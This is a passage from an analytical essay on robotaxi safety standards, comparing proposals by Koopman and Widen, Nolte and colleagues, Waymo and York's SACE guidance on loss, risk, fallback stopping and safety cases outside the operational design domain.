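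Delays are harder to classify. If a robotaxi holds up a fire engine for two minutes, there may be no injuries, but someone is more likely to die in the fire. The standards' definition of risk can cover such a delay if analysts follow the consequences beyond the vehicle. ISO 21448 assumes that most losses will come from crashes, so analysts may well consider only those. Koopman and Widen would count the public disruption itself as a loss.

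"Minimal risk condition" is the least useful term for finding these losses, because they can be recorded as successes under it. For example, the definition does not exclude a final stop with a person under the car. The UN's rules on reporting incidents may have a similar gap. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal about those rules, the "failure to achieve" category does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way there. It is also unclear whether the Waymo cars were in such a condition, since a car waiting for an answer has only paused its trip. Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3.

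### Whether stopping should be the default

One advantage of stopping without pulling over is that it requires little of a vehicle that may be malfunctioning. To pull over, the vehicle has to detect correctly where it is, what is beside it and whether anyone is in the way. It may have got these wrong, as happened in the dragging. Stopping in place is also easier to test than searching for somewhere to park.

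But a stopped vehicle depends on other drivers to avoid it. Suppose the robotaxi stops in a motorway lane during the storm, when drivers can see only 50 metres ahead. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 149 metres to stop. With the same reaction time and braking, only a driver going slower than about 33 mph could stop in time.

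The choice between staying and moving can be written as a comparison. Let m be the probability of serious harm while the vehicle moves to a better place, r the probability per minute if it stays in the lane, s the probability per minute in the better place, and t the number of minutes until someone can clear it. Moving is safer when

m < (r − s) × t

If moving the vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm and staying in the lane adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute, moving is safer when the wait for retrieval is longer than ten minutes. After a collision with a pedestrian whom the vehicle has lost track of, moving could be almost certain to cause harm, so the vehicle should stay put. When many vehicles are stranded at once, the wait is longer because the retrieval crews are busy. If a fire engine is stuck behind the vehicle, the risk of staying should include the danger to the people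 waiting for the fire engine, and even a short wait may be too long.

The vehicle has to estimate these numbers and can get them wrong. The Cruise robotaxi would have got m badly wrong, because it had classified the crash as a side impact. Koopman and Widen also doubt that the engineers of a single vehicle can analyse every effect on the surrounding city, and suggest simple rules instead. A robotaxi might have to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. It might also have to avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

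Koopman adds that after a crash, the vehicle should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. This rule can conflict with the fire engine rule if a robotaxi has just hit someone and is also blocking the road, so developers need to decide in advance which rule takes priority. The dragging suggests that keeping the car still should take priority, at least until a person has checked.

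Stopping seems a sensible first response to a collision or a loss of perception, but a poor final one. A developer whose fallback relies on stopping should also have to show how the vehicle will get out of the way, and how long that will take when hundreds of other vehicles have stopped at the same time.

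## Proposals to redefine loss and risk

Most current safety definitions do not count it as a loss when a robotaxi holds up a fire engine without injuring anyone. Koopman and Widen propose new definitions that would. They also want developers to satisfy a list of separate limits, not just a ceiling on total risk. These limits come from stakeholders such as passengers, pedestrians, fire crews and regulators.

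| Term | Current definition in UL 4600 | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A substantive adverse outcome, from property damage to human death | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and negative effects on society |
| Risk | Probability of a loss event combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
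| Safety constraint | None | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system |
| Acceptable | Sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case sets | Meets every safety constraint, as a safety case shows |

These terms would be easiest to add to UL 4600, since it already uses the word "loss". Koopman and Widen would accept narrower terms in ISO 26262 if design teams could use the broader ones and still conform to the standard.

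### The reasons for each change

The new definition of loss includes "negative societal externalities", which are burdens the vehicle imposes on other people. It also omits the word "substantive", so a developer would have to record small losses, although a note allows some types of loss to have a very low severity. The same note says that blame does not affect whether a loss occurred. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits a robotaxi that had time to stop. Blaming the driver does not prevent similar crashes, which better software could avoid.

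The proposed definition of risk replaces severity with "importance to stakeholders" because probability and severity describe only one event at a time. Those measures work well when the aim is to reduce total harm and money can compensate the victims, but they don't show whether the same people keep getting hurt. Under the new definition, ten similar injuries to children leaving school buses could count for more than ten times as much as one. However, importance is harder to measure than severity, and the result depends on whom the analysts ask.

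Safety constraints cover requirements that are hard to express as a probability of harm, such as obeying traffic law. They can also include the older criteria, such as absence of unreasonable risk or a cap on any single risk. Because a constraint can apply to "other aspects of the system", a system can violate it without causing a loss. For example, a regulator could limit how often a vehicle fails to detect an ODD exit. Koopman and Widen do not give this example, but it would fill a gap, since the current vocabulary has no precise term for that failure.

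Under UL 4600, the developer's safety case determines how much risk is acceptable. The new definition of "acceptable" gives the developer less freedom by also requiring them to meet limits that other people set. Koopman and Widen prefer "acceptable safety" to "safe" alone, because the constraints have to address who must find the safety acceptable.

### Adding up risk or meeting every limit

The old and new definitions lead to different decision rules. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate total risk by combining the probability of a crash, its consequences and the exposure to each scenario, then adding up the results across the ODD. If pᵢ is the probability of loss i, with exposure included, and sᵢ is its severity, a regulator could use this rule:

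accept if Σ pᵢ × sᵢ ≤ R

Here R is the highest total risk that the regulator will allow. Under Koopman and Widen's definitions, the rule becomes:

accept only if gⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for every j

Each g is a quantity the regulator can measure, such as pedestrian deaths per year, and each L is the limit on that quantity. Total risk can be one of these quantities, so the second rule can include the first.

Koopman and Widen imagine automated driving that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. With invented numbers for one city, the annual deaths might be:

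| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

If every death has the same severity, the total risk halves and the regulator accepts the vehicles under the first rule. Under the second rule, the regulator rejects them if one of the constraints limits pedestrian deaths to 20.

The regulator could instead keep a single total and give pedestrian deaths more weight. If each counts as w occupant deaths, the total goes from 20w + 80 to 40w + 10, which is an increase when w exceeds 3.5. With a weight of 4, the total rises from 160 to 170 and the regulator rejects the vehicles. But if 37 pedestrians died instead of 40, the total would be 158 and the regulator would accept the vehicles, even though 17 more pedestrians would die each year than before.

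Koopman objects to any single weighted total because it allows one group's safety concerns to outweigh another's. The alternative is what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, in which people set a threshold for each requirement and accept a design that meets every threshold. Developers can still improve a design beyond the thresholds, but they cannot use a very good result on one requirement to excuse a failure on another.

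This protection can increase total deaths. If the regulator rejects the vehicles in the example, 50 more people die each year than if it accepts them. If developers need two years to fix the problem with pedestrians, that means 100 more deaths. Koopman acknowledges that meeting every constraint may save fewer lives at first, but expects the public to reject vehicles that shift danger onto vulnerable people. The case for a strict limit is therefore strongest when a fix is close, and much weaker if nobody knows how to protect the pedestrians without losing the benefit to occupants.

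### Rolling stops and the Tenderloin

In 2022, Tesla recalled the cars it had programmed to roll through stop signs. Koopman and Widen consider a hypothetical study finding that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and so improved safety overall. Under the first rule, this would count in favour of the feature. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still consider a car unreasonably risky if it broke traffic law by design, and they point out that its maker could be liable for negligence if the car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

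Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, write that courts judge each case on its facts, so having saved a thousand lives does not excuse a person for a homicide. They think companies that find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it instead of programming cars to break it.

The US regulator NHTSA looks for specific defects and dangerous behaviours, and has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces risk overall. A constraint against breaking traffic law would therefore bring the definition closer to existing practice. But it would need exceptions, because a driver may have to break a normal rule to make room for an ambulance. Koopman's version allows "justifiable deviations", and somebody would have to decide which ones qualify.

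Of the 74 fire department reports, 11 (15%) came from the Tenderloin. Most of these events caused delay or distraction but no injury, so they would add almost nothing to a total of probability times severity. Under the proposed definition of risk, analysts would also consider that a small, disadvantaged district experiences a noticeable share of the disruption.

The figure alone does not show that robotaxis behaved worse in the Tenderloin. The district has unusually many emergency calls, so robotaxis probably met fire crews more often there. One would expect 11 incidents if 15% of all such meetings took place in the district, but only about four if 5% did. Residents might object in either case, since they experience the disruption whatever its cause.

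The right constraint is also unclear. A cap on test driving in the Tenderloin would reduce disruption but could leave residents with less access to robotaxis. A strict citywide limit on obstructing fire crews would help the Tenderloin most, because crews are called there so often, and would not exclude the district from the service.

### Whether "harm" already covers these losses

In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) agree that technical standards take too narrow a view, but object that existing definitions of risk already allow a broader one. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". If reaching fires quickly is one of a city's objectives, a robotaxi that might delay a fire engine is already a risk under that definition.

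The narrower technical definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards committees on how to write about safety. It defines risk and harm in much the same way as IEC 61508, so harm covers people, property and the environment. Nolte and colleagues would keep the formula but broaden "harm" to mean the violation of stakeholders' values, such as physical wellbeing, mobility and legality, which people can rank by importance.

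They argue that the new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. In their view, "loss" describes the effects of harm, while the harm itself is the violation of what people need or value. The table applies both proposals to the cases above, but its entries are interpretations because neither paper goes through the cases in this way.

| Case | Koopman and Widen | Nolte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
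| Robotaxi delays a fire engine, nobody hurt | Loss to society | Harm to mobility, and a risk to physical wellbeing |
| Car rolls through a stop sign, no crash | Breach of a constraint, perhaps with no loss | Harm to legality |
| Incidents concentrate in one district | Pattern of losses | Harm to fairness, if stakeholders value it |

The second approach handles the rolling stop more neatly, because it counts breaking the law as a harm and needs no separate category for it. It is less explicit about patterns, so an analyst could record 11 small harms to mobility without noticing that they happened in the same place.

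Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that companies have an incentive to choose the cheapest reading, which is a reply to the argument that broad readings are enough. They also want the text of a standard to be clear without separate guidance. This is a good reason not to rely on Guide 51 as it stands, since a company could fairly point out that the guide's definition of harm does not mention delays.

The reply is less effective against the stakeholder-values proposal, which would also change the wording. Companies could also interpret Koopman and Widen's definitions in ways that require little of them. For example, a developer could give every blocked road a very low severity, or consult only stakeholders likely to agree with it.

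The two papers differ more in how they treat trade-offs. Nolte and colleagues emphasise that developers must balance safety against mobility, because an extremely cautious vehicle would be of little use. Koopman and Widen would allow that trade-off only after the vehicle has met every constraint. The positions are compatible if the constraints still permit a useful vehicle.

### The evidence for positive risk balance

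Positive risk balance is the first decision rule that uses human driving as the limit. An automated vehicle passes if it causes less total harm than people would cause driving the same distance in comparable conditions. The idea became influential through a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they were expected to reduce harm. The rule is appealing because it counts every victim equally and does not hold back a life-saving technology for being imperfect.

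The evidence is much better than it was in 2024, when Koopman and Widen wrote and robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

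| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

In these results, injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by more than injury crashes overall, unlike in the example where pedestrian deaths doubled. Waymo would therefore also satisfy a constraint against shifting injuries onto pedestrians.

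*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, is consistent with these results. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rates from 2021 to 2024 were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

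The benefit varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Koopman and Widen had worried about robotaxis that other drivers keep hitting from behind. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that this happened 40% less often to Waymo's cars than to human drivers.

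A fair comparison with human drivers is difficult. Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where they drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes does not depend on it.

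Koopman and Widen describe another problem, which they call risk subsidy. Suppose an older fleet has 10 crashes per million miles, and new cars with automatic emergency braking have 6 when people drive them. If a computer drives the new cars and has 9, it has 10% fewer crashes than the old fleet but 50% more than people driving the same cars, so the braking system's benefit hides the computer's weaker driving.

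However, they accept that a margin of ten times or more could make minor differences between the groups unimportant. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is about 19 times lower than its benchmark, and its rate of all injury crashes is about 5.6 times lower. The serious-injury result is therefore hard to dismiss as an unfair comparison, although it rests on only about three crashes.

Deaths are too rare to settle the question yet. Koopman and Widen give a US average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 3.7 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, with a 12% chance of causing one or none by luck alone. Koopman argues in a 2026 essay that no company has enough data for a credible conclusion about fatality rates, and warns that a software update could introduce a major safety problem that past averages would not predict.

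Total crashes could also rise even if crashes per mile fall, because cheap robotaxis may increase traffic. If the death rate per mile fell by 20% while people travelled 40% further by car, deaths would rise by 12%. Koopman therefore wants a constraint on harm per capita, especially if robotaxis draw passengers away from safer public transport.

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road-safety offices, disagrees. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". This argument is strong for crashes, where the data now favour Waymo, but weaker for blocked fire engines, because crash statistics do not include them.

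### Waymo's criteria for unreasonable risk

Waymo also uses more than crash statistics to decide whether its cars are ready. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to decide this. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and their Waymo colleagues (2025) propose twelve criteria. They argue that the decision must consider both total harm and behaviour in individual situations, and they cite Koopman and Widen in calling the choice between the two a false one.

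Six of the criteria mainly concern engineering and risk management: system safety analysis, cybersecurity, checking that the vehicle meets its requirements, assessing bugs, tracking unresolved risks, and monitoring the fleet in service. The other six concern driving:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Outcomes when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a reference such as an unimpaired, attentive driver |
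| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, compared with target rates |
| Road rules | Test scores and rates of compliance, compared with targets |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Coverage of foreseeable dangerous scenarios, the discovery of new ones, and performance in them |

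This list covers most of what Koopman and Widen wanted to add. The impeded-progress criterion includes delays to other vehicles, and the road-rules criterion would cover rolling stops. A company can therefore address these problems under the existing definition of safety. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) also keeps that definition, but requires the vehicle to meet risk thresholds that depend on stakeholders, for overall performance and for individual scenarios.

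Waymo's decision process differs from both rules described above. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine every source of risk into one number, so managers use judgement to weigh the criteria together. The specialists responsible for each method recommend targets and report the results. A steering committee of senior staff reviews them, and a Safety Board approves the targets and decides on the release.

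The board can also reduce risk by approving a release with conditions. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather.

No criterion takes priority over the others, and a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk. A release could therefore go ahead despite missing one target. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, that release would not be "acceptable" if the target were a safety constraint. Favarò and colleagues add that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Their flexible approach is understandable when some measurements are new and uncertain, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the judgement of the company's staff.

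The paper also omits the targets. About seven months after Waymo published the criterion for impeded progress, its cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut, and outsiders cannot tell whether that event exceeded the target. None of the twelve criteria specifically addresses detecting an ODD exit, although some of the requirements behind them may cover it.

### Who sets the limits

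Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will eventually need to agree on minimum benchmarks. Koopman and Widen want stakeholders to have a say, but do not explain how to choose the stakeholders or settle disagreements between them. They describe their definitions as the start of a discussion.

Public opinion gives no clear threshold. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research in which most people rated their own driving as above average, and in which matching human safety was far from enough for people to accept automated vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists viewed the vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold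 improvement. Waymo's current record on serious injuries would meet the four-to-five-times threshold but not the hundredfold one.

Elected governments have a better claim to set the limits than companies do. According to Nolte and colleagues, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State, a government minister, to set safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also refers to traffic offences and inconvenience to the public, so the government could set limits on more than injuries.

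Limits can conflict, whoever sets them. Suppose a city allows at most 2 pedestrian injuries and 30 strandings per 10 million miles, and a developer can adjust how readily its robotaxi stops when it is unsure:

| Setting | Pedestrian injuries | Strandings | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 50 | No |
| Medium | 3 | 35 | No |
| Bold | 4 | 20 | No |

None of these settings is acceptable under the proposed definition. The developer could improve the software or restrict the ODD to streets where the robotaxi can meet both limits. Otherwise, the city would have to relax one of the limits or do without the robotaxi.

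Germany's rules already contain a conflict of this kind. Nolte and colleagues point out that under one provision, automated vehicles must not impair traffic safety or flow, or endanger anyone's life or limb. Taken literally, this would prohibit every automated vehicle, since some risk always remains. Another part of German law gives human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable. With such a ranking, the city in the example could enforce the injury limit first and then reduce strandings as far as possible. The ranking helps less when a stranded car is blocking an ambulance, because lives are at stake on both sides.

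Adding more limits also makes it more likely that a good vehicle will fail one by chance. If an acceptable vehicle has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent limits, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The regulator could collect more data or allow a margin for error, but rare events such as crashes near school buses would take a long time to measure. Searching the records afterwards for any district or group with more incidents than average would produce even more false alarms. Deciding in advance which groups to check would reduce them, but the regulator could then miss an unexpected pattern.

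## Proposals to redefine the safety case

Under Koopman and Widen's definitions, a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint. A great deal therefore depends on what counts as a safety case. UL 4600 and Def Stan 00-56 use the term for an argument that a system is safe in a given environment, which need not cover a robotaxi caught in a storm beyond its limits. Koopman and Widen change most of that definition:

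| Def Stan 00-56 and UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" | The same | None |
| "compelling, comprehensible and valid" | "compelling, comprehensible, and sound" | The premises must also be true |
| No mention of the developer's methods | "safety engineering efforts have ensured" the result | Good test results are not enough |
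| The system "is safe" | It "meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints" | The developer must meet limits that stakeholders set |
| "for a given application" | Removed | The argument must deal with misuse |
| "in a given environment" | Removed | The argument must deal with ODD exits |

Koopman and Widen deliberately removed the environment from the definition of a safety case because engineers cannot assume that they have described a vehicle's surroundings fully, or that the surroundings will stay the same. They want the vehicle to be acceptably safe in whatever conditions it meets, even if all it can do is detect that it has exceeded its limits and reduce the risk.

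The phrase "given environment" can also cause trouble for a vehicle that never leaves its ODD. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the definition is broken, citing crashes into an articulated bus and a utility pole. Both objects are ordinary on city streets. The given environment in a safety case may nominally include them even though nobody has tested how the vehicle handles them.

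Removing "given application" has a similar purpose. If a driver switches on a motorway-only system on a road with cross traffic, the old definition excludes that drive from the safety argument. Under the new definition, the developer must explain what prevents such misuse or limits the damage.

Koopman and Widen define safety engineering as a methodical process that continues throughout a system's life and includes at least hazard analysis, risk assessment, risk mitigation, validation and feedback from the field. They add that it must go beyond "brute force test validation". Suppose a company's cars have driven ten million miles without a serious injury, but the company has never analysed their hazards. The record could help show that the cars meet a limit on injuries, but would not amount to a safety case. The heavy-tail argument, if correct, supports the requirement to go beyond testing.

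This part of the definition is harder to apply before a vehicle's first release, when there is no feedback from the field. The developer can only show that it has a working process for collecting reports and acting on them.

### Valid and sound arguments

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises really are true. A developer might argue:

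1. The robotaxi drives safely in up to 10 mm/h of rain.
2. It never drives in heavier rain.
3. Therefore, it always drives safely in the rain.

This argument is valid, but if a cloudburst starts while the robotaxi is on the road, premise 2 is false and the argument is unsound.

A safety case can also fail because it rests on a false premise about requirements. In episode 514 of the engineering podcast *Embedded*, Koopman recalls rental scooters that braked suddenly and threw their riders. As a possible cause, he imagines a payment system that applies the brake when it registers that the rider has not paid, without checking whether the scooter is moving. A safety case for such a scooter might conclude that the software is safe because it meets its requirements and any software that meets them is safe. The argument would be valid, but the second premise would be false.

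Koopman and Widen give no reason for replacing "valid" with "sound". Their explanation of the new definition is about constraints and the environment, and Koopman's later slides repeat "sound" without comment.

The change may also matter less than the logic suggests. Def Stan 00-56 may use "valid" in its everyday sense, roughly "well founded". The old definition also requires the case to be compelling, and a case with an obviously false premise would not be.

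Most safety arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For example, millions of safe miles make it likely, but not certain, that the next mile will be safe. Assessors can rarely be certain of the premises either. If a safety case depends on 50 independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Requiring a safety case to be "sound" is therefore more useful as a reminder to check the premises than as a standard that developers can prove they have met.

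### When a human still enforces the limits

Koopman and Widen remove the environment from the definition of a safety case, but they do not require every machine to enforce its own operational design domain (ODD). In a note to the definition, they write that "ODD enforcement might be allocated to human operators in the safety case when appropriate". An aircraft with a pilot or a car with a supervising driver could therefore still have a safety case.

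The safety case then has to cover the person's role. Under the old definition, a carmaker could argue that its steering system is safe on controlled-access highways and leave it to drivers to use it only there. The new definition would also require the carmaker to claim that drivers do so, and to support that claim with evidence of how they behave. NHTSA's findings on foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot would be evidence against such a claim.

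A robotaxi company might split the job between a dispatcher and its cars. The dispatcher could keep the cars at the depot when the forecast is bad, and the company could support this part of the argument with records of how often cars set out in bad weather. The dispatcher cannot do much about a cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast, so the car would have to detect it. Koopman and Widen do not explain when giving the job to a human is "appropriate". A reasonable test would be whether the person can find out about the problem early enough to act.

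### Whether anyone could support a claim with no environment

The main objection to the new definition is that safety evidence is always gathered under particular conditions. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins write that engineers can demonstrate safety only within a defined context, whether or not the system is autonomous. Their example is a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the shuttle's front laser scanner fails, the danger depends on what the shuttle is doing, what is around it, and whether it is about to reach a pedestrian crossing. They conclude that autonomous systems need a more precisely defined context than other machines because there may be no human to deal with surprises.

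This is a strong objection if "regardless of the real-world environment" means literally any environment. No developer can test a robotaxi in every kind of volcanic ash or on every bridge that might collapse. The nuclear industry handles this problem with a "design basis", which sets the worst conditions a plant must withstand. A robotaxi's safety case would also need a limit, which stakeholders could set through the safety constraints.

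The old definition also depends on a complete description of the operating environment, which developers may be unable to supply. Osborne and Hawkins accept that describing an open environment completely could be "an intractable task", and that a system will inevitably leave the conditions it was built for. They propose starting with a rough description and adding detail only where the design or the safety analysis shows a need for it. For example, "moisture" might matter because it makes the ground slippery or because it blurs a camera, and engineers cannot tell which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. This approach saves a lot of work, but it doesn't help with a condition, such as smoke, that nothing in the analysis leads anyone to consider.

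The new definition is also easier to satisfy than it first appears, because a vehicle does not have to drive normally everywhere. Suppose stakeholders set a limit L on the total chance of harm per hour. The earlier formula for total harm can be rearranged to give the highest acceptable risk outside the ODD:

P(harm | outside) ≤ [L − P(harm | inside) × P(inside)] / P(outside)

Suppose the limit is one harmful event per million hours, and the robotaxi causes one per ten million hours inside its ODD and spends 0.1% of its time outside. It can then cause up to one harmful event per 1,100 hours outside the ODD, about 9,000 times the rate inside, and still meet the limit. Evidence that a car usually slows down and stops safely in a storm might be enough, even if the car could never carry passengers through one.

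The calculation still needs an ODD boundary to define what counts as inside or outside. It also needs an estimate of the time spent outside, which weather records can provide for heavy rain but not for conditions that nobody has listed. If the robotaxi spent 1% of its time outside instead of 0.1%, the limit would be ten times stricter, at about one harmful event per 11,000 hours.

The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the ODD in the argument, but not to let it limit the main claim. Koopman and Widen's proposal is compatible with this, since they removed the environment only from the definition and still expect vehicles to have operating limits. They do not show how to organise the resulting argument.

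### York's argument for operation outside the boundary

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), keeps the traditional definition of a safety case, including its reference to a given environment. Yet the main claim in its model argument is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". Two claims support this, one about operation inside the defined context and one about operation outside it.

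York first issued the guidance in July 2022, about two years before Koopman and Widen's paper, and the 2026 version mainly revises the stage on verification. Hawkins also co-wrote the paper that the main objection comes from, so the two-part argument comes from someone who thinks safety needs a defined context. *The Safety of Autonomy* states that autonomous systems do not overturn established safety concepts, but that engineers need to extend or revise existing methods.

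SACE has eight stages, and the seventh covers operation outside the intended operating context. SACE applies to any autonomous system, so it uses the broader term "operational domain model" for what the car industry usually calls the ODD. The guidance gives several ways a system can end up outside its operating context. A flash flood may arrive without warning, or the system may detect the boundary too late. The boundary may also be vague. For example, a farm robot approved for rain but not snow may be unable to detect when sleet has turned into snow. The system may also detect the boundary but have nobody to take over, so that continuing to operate autonomously is the safest option.

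The stage begins with a description of how conditions outside the ODD differ from those inside it. Engineers use it to work out which situations could be dangerous, applying established hazard-analysis methods and consulting people who know the surroundings. For example, a storm might blow a drone out to sea, where its usual response of landing would put it in the water. Hawkins and colleagues admit that engineers can analyse only the conditions they can imagine.

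The developer then has to show that the system can recognise the boundary. Since sensors cannot measure every condition directly, the system may need a substitute measurement. In one of the guidance's examples, a car with a maximum permitted rainfall uses its windscreen wiper sensor to detect when it is nearing that limit. The wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the limit, so the car can treat that setting as the boundary. In another example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of 20 km/h, uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. Both boundaries exclude some conditions the system could handle, which leaves a margin of safety.

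Engineers check recognition as the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters. In each case, the system might react too early or too late, raise a false alarm, miss the boundary, or keep its last answer for too long or not long enough. For example, a robotaxi that stops its trip when it measures 8 mm/h of rain and resumes as soon as the reading drops will keep stopping and starting if the rain varies between 7 and 9 mm/h. It could instead wait until the rain has stayed below 6 mm/h for five minutes before resuming. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so simulation and analysis may also be necessary, according to the guidance.

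After that, the developer examines the changes between four states:

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| System in control | Normal operation | Higher risk, ideally brief |
| System not in control | Human operation or standby | Human operation or standby |

Each of the four states can change into any of the other three, which gives twelve transitions. SACE's example is a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels. If the channel keeps narrowing and widening, the ship repeatedly hands control to the crew and takes it back. It might keep control too long in a narrow stretch, or hand over in a wide one when the crew is not ready.

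The general version of this model fits a crewed ship better than a robotaxi. It describes giving up autonomous control outside the ODD as a change that "should be safe". For an empty robotaxi, this could mean stopping in a traffic lane during the storm. The model also treats resuming autonomous control outside the ODD as an error that should never happen, but a robotaxi stranded in front of a fire engine may need to do that. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to draw up a model for their own system, and a robotaxi company would have to change both entries.

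The next task is to choose a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the ODD. The best option is often to return to the ODD, as a robot submarine that has sunk too deep can do by rising. A car in unsuitable weather cannot change the weather, so it needs another response. A satellite that loses contact with the ground may switch to a safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the sun and listens for commands.

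If the strategy is to hand over to a human, the developer has to consider how long the handover takes. The guidance cites research in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. At 65 mph, a car covers about a kilometre in that time. People who rarely take over also lose their skill, and they usually have to take over when conditions are difficult.

The choice of strategy must take account of the risks stakeholders are willing to accept, and the developer must document those risks. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a carmaker's engineers often judge whether a risk is acceptable, although passengers and other road users bear it. This is close to Koopman and Widen's concern about stakeholders, but the guidance does not give the people who bear the risk a veto.

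Finally, the developer verifies that the system carries out the strategy and assembles the argument. The claim of safety outside the ODD depends on three supporting claims: the system detects when it is leaving, it follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe, and it stays safe as it crosses the boundary in either direction. The first claim is the most fragile, since the strategy depends on it. SACE accepts that perfect recognition is impossible and asks developers to find and mitigate the dangerous failures. The robotaxi also needs protection that works even when it fails to detect that it is leaving the ODD, such as slowing down whenever it cannot see far ahead.

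### One robotaxi, three safety cases

A small example shows how the approaches differ. A company wants to run a robotaxi on mapped city streets in up to 10 mm/h of rain. Its main claim could take any of these forms:

| Form | Main claim |
|---|---|
| Old definition | The robotaxi is acceptably safe as a taxi on the mapped streets in up to 10 mm/h of rain. |
| New definition | Safety engineering has ensured that the robotaxi meets all its safety constraints. |
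| York's two-part form | The robotaxi is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, because it is sufficiently safe inside its ODD and remains so outside it. |

Suppose the stakeholders' constraints include the limit of one harmful event per million hours in all conditions and a maximum delay for fire engines. The next table shows the evidence that each claim requires, before any extra requirements from a particular standard:

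| Situation | Old definition | New definition | York's two-part form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in light rain | Hazard analysis and tests | Hazard analysis, and tests against each constraint | Hazard analysis and tests |
| A forecast storm | None | Evidence that the dispatcher or the car prevents the trip | Evidence that the car does not start driving itself outside the ODD |
| A sudden cloudburst | None | Evidence that the car still meets the constraints | Separate tests of detection, crossing the boundary and the response |
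| Smoke that nobody listed | None specific to smoke | Evidence that the constraints still hold | Evidence only if the analysis identifies smoke |
| A delayed fire engine | Only if the developer counts delay as unsafe | Measured delays | Only if "sufficiently safe" covers delay |
| Problems found after release | None | A process for feedback and correction | Left to a separate process |

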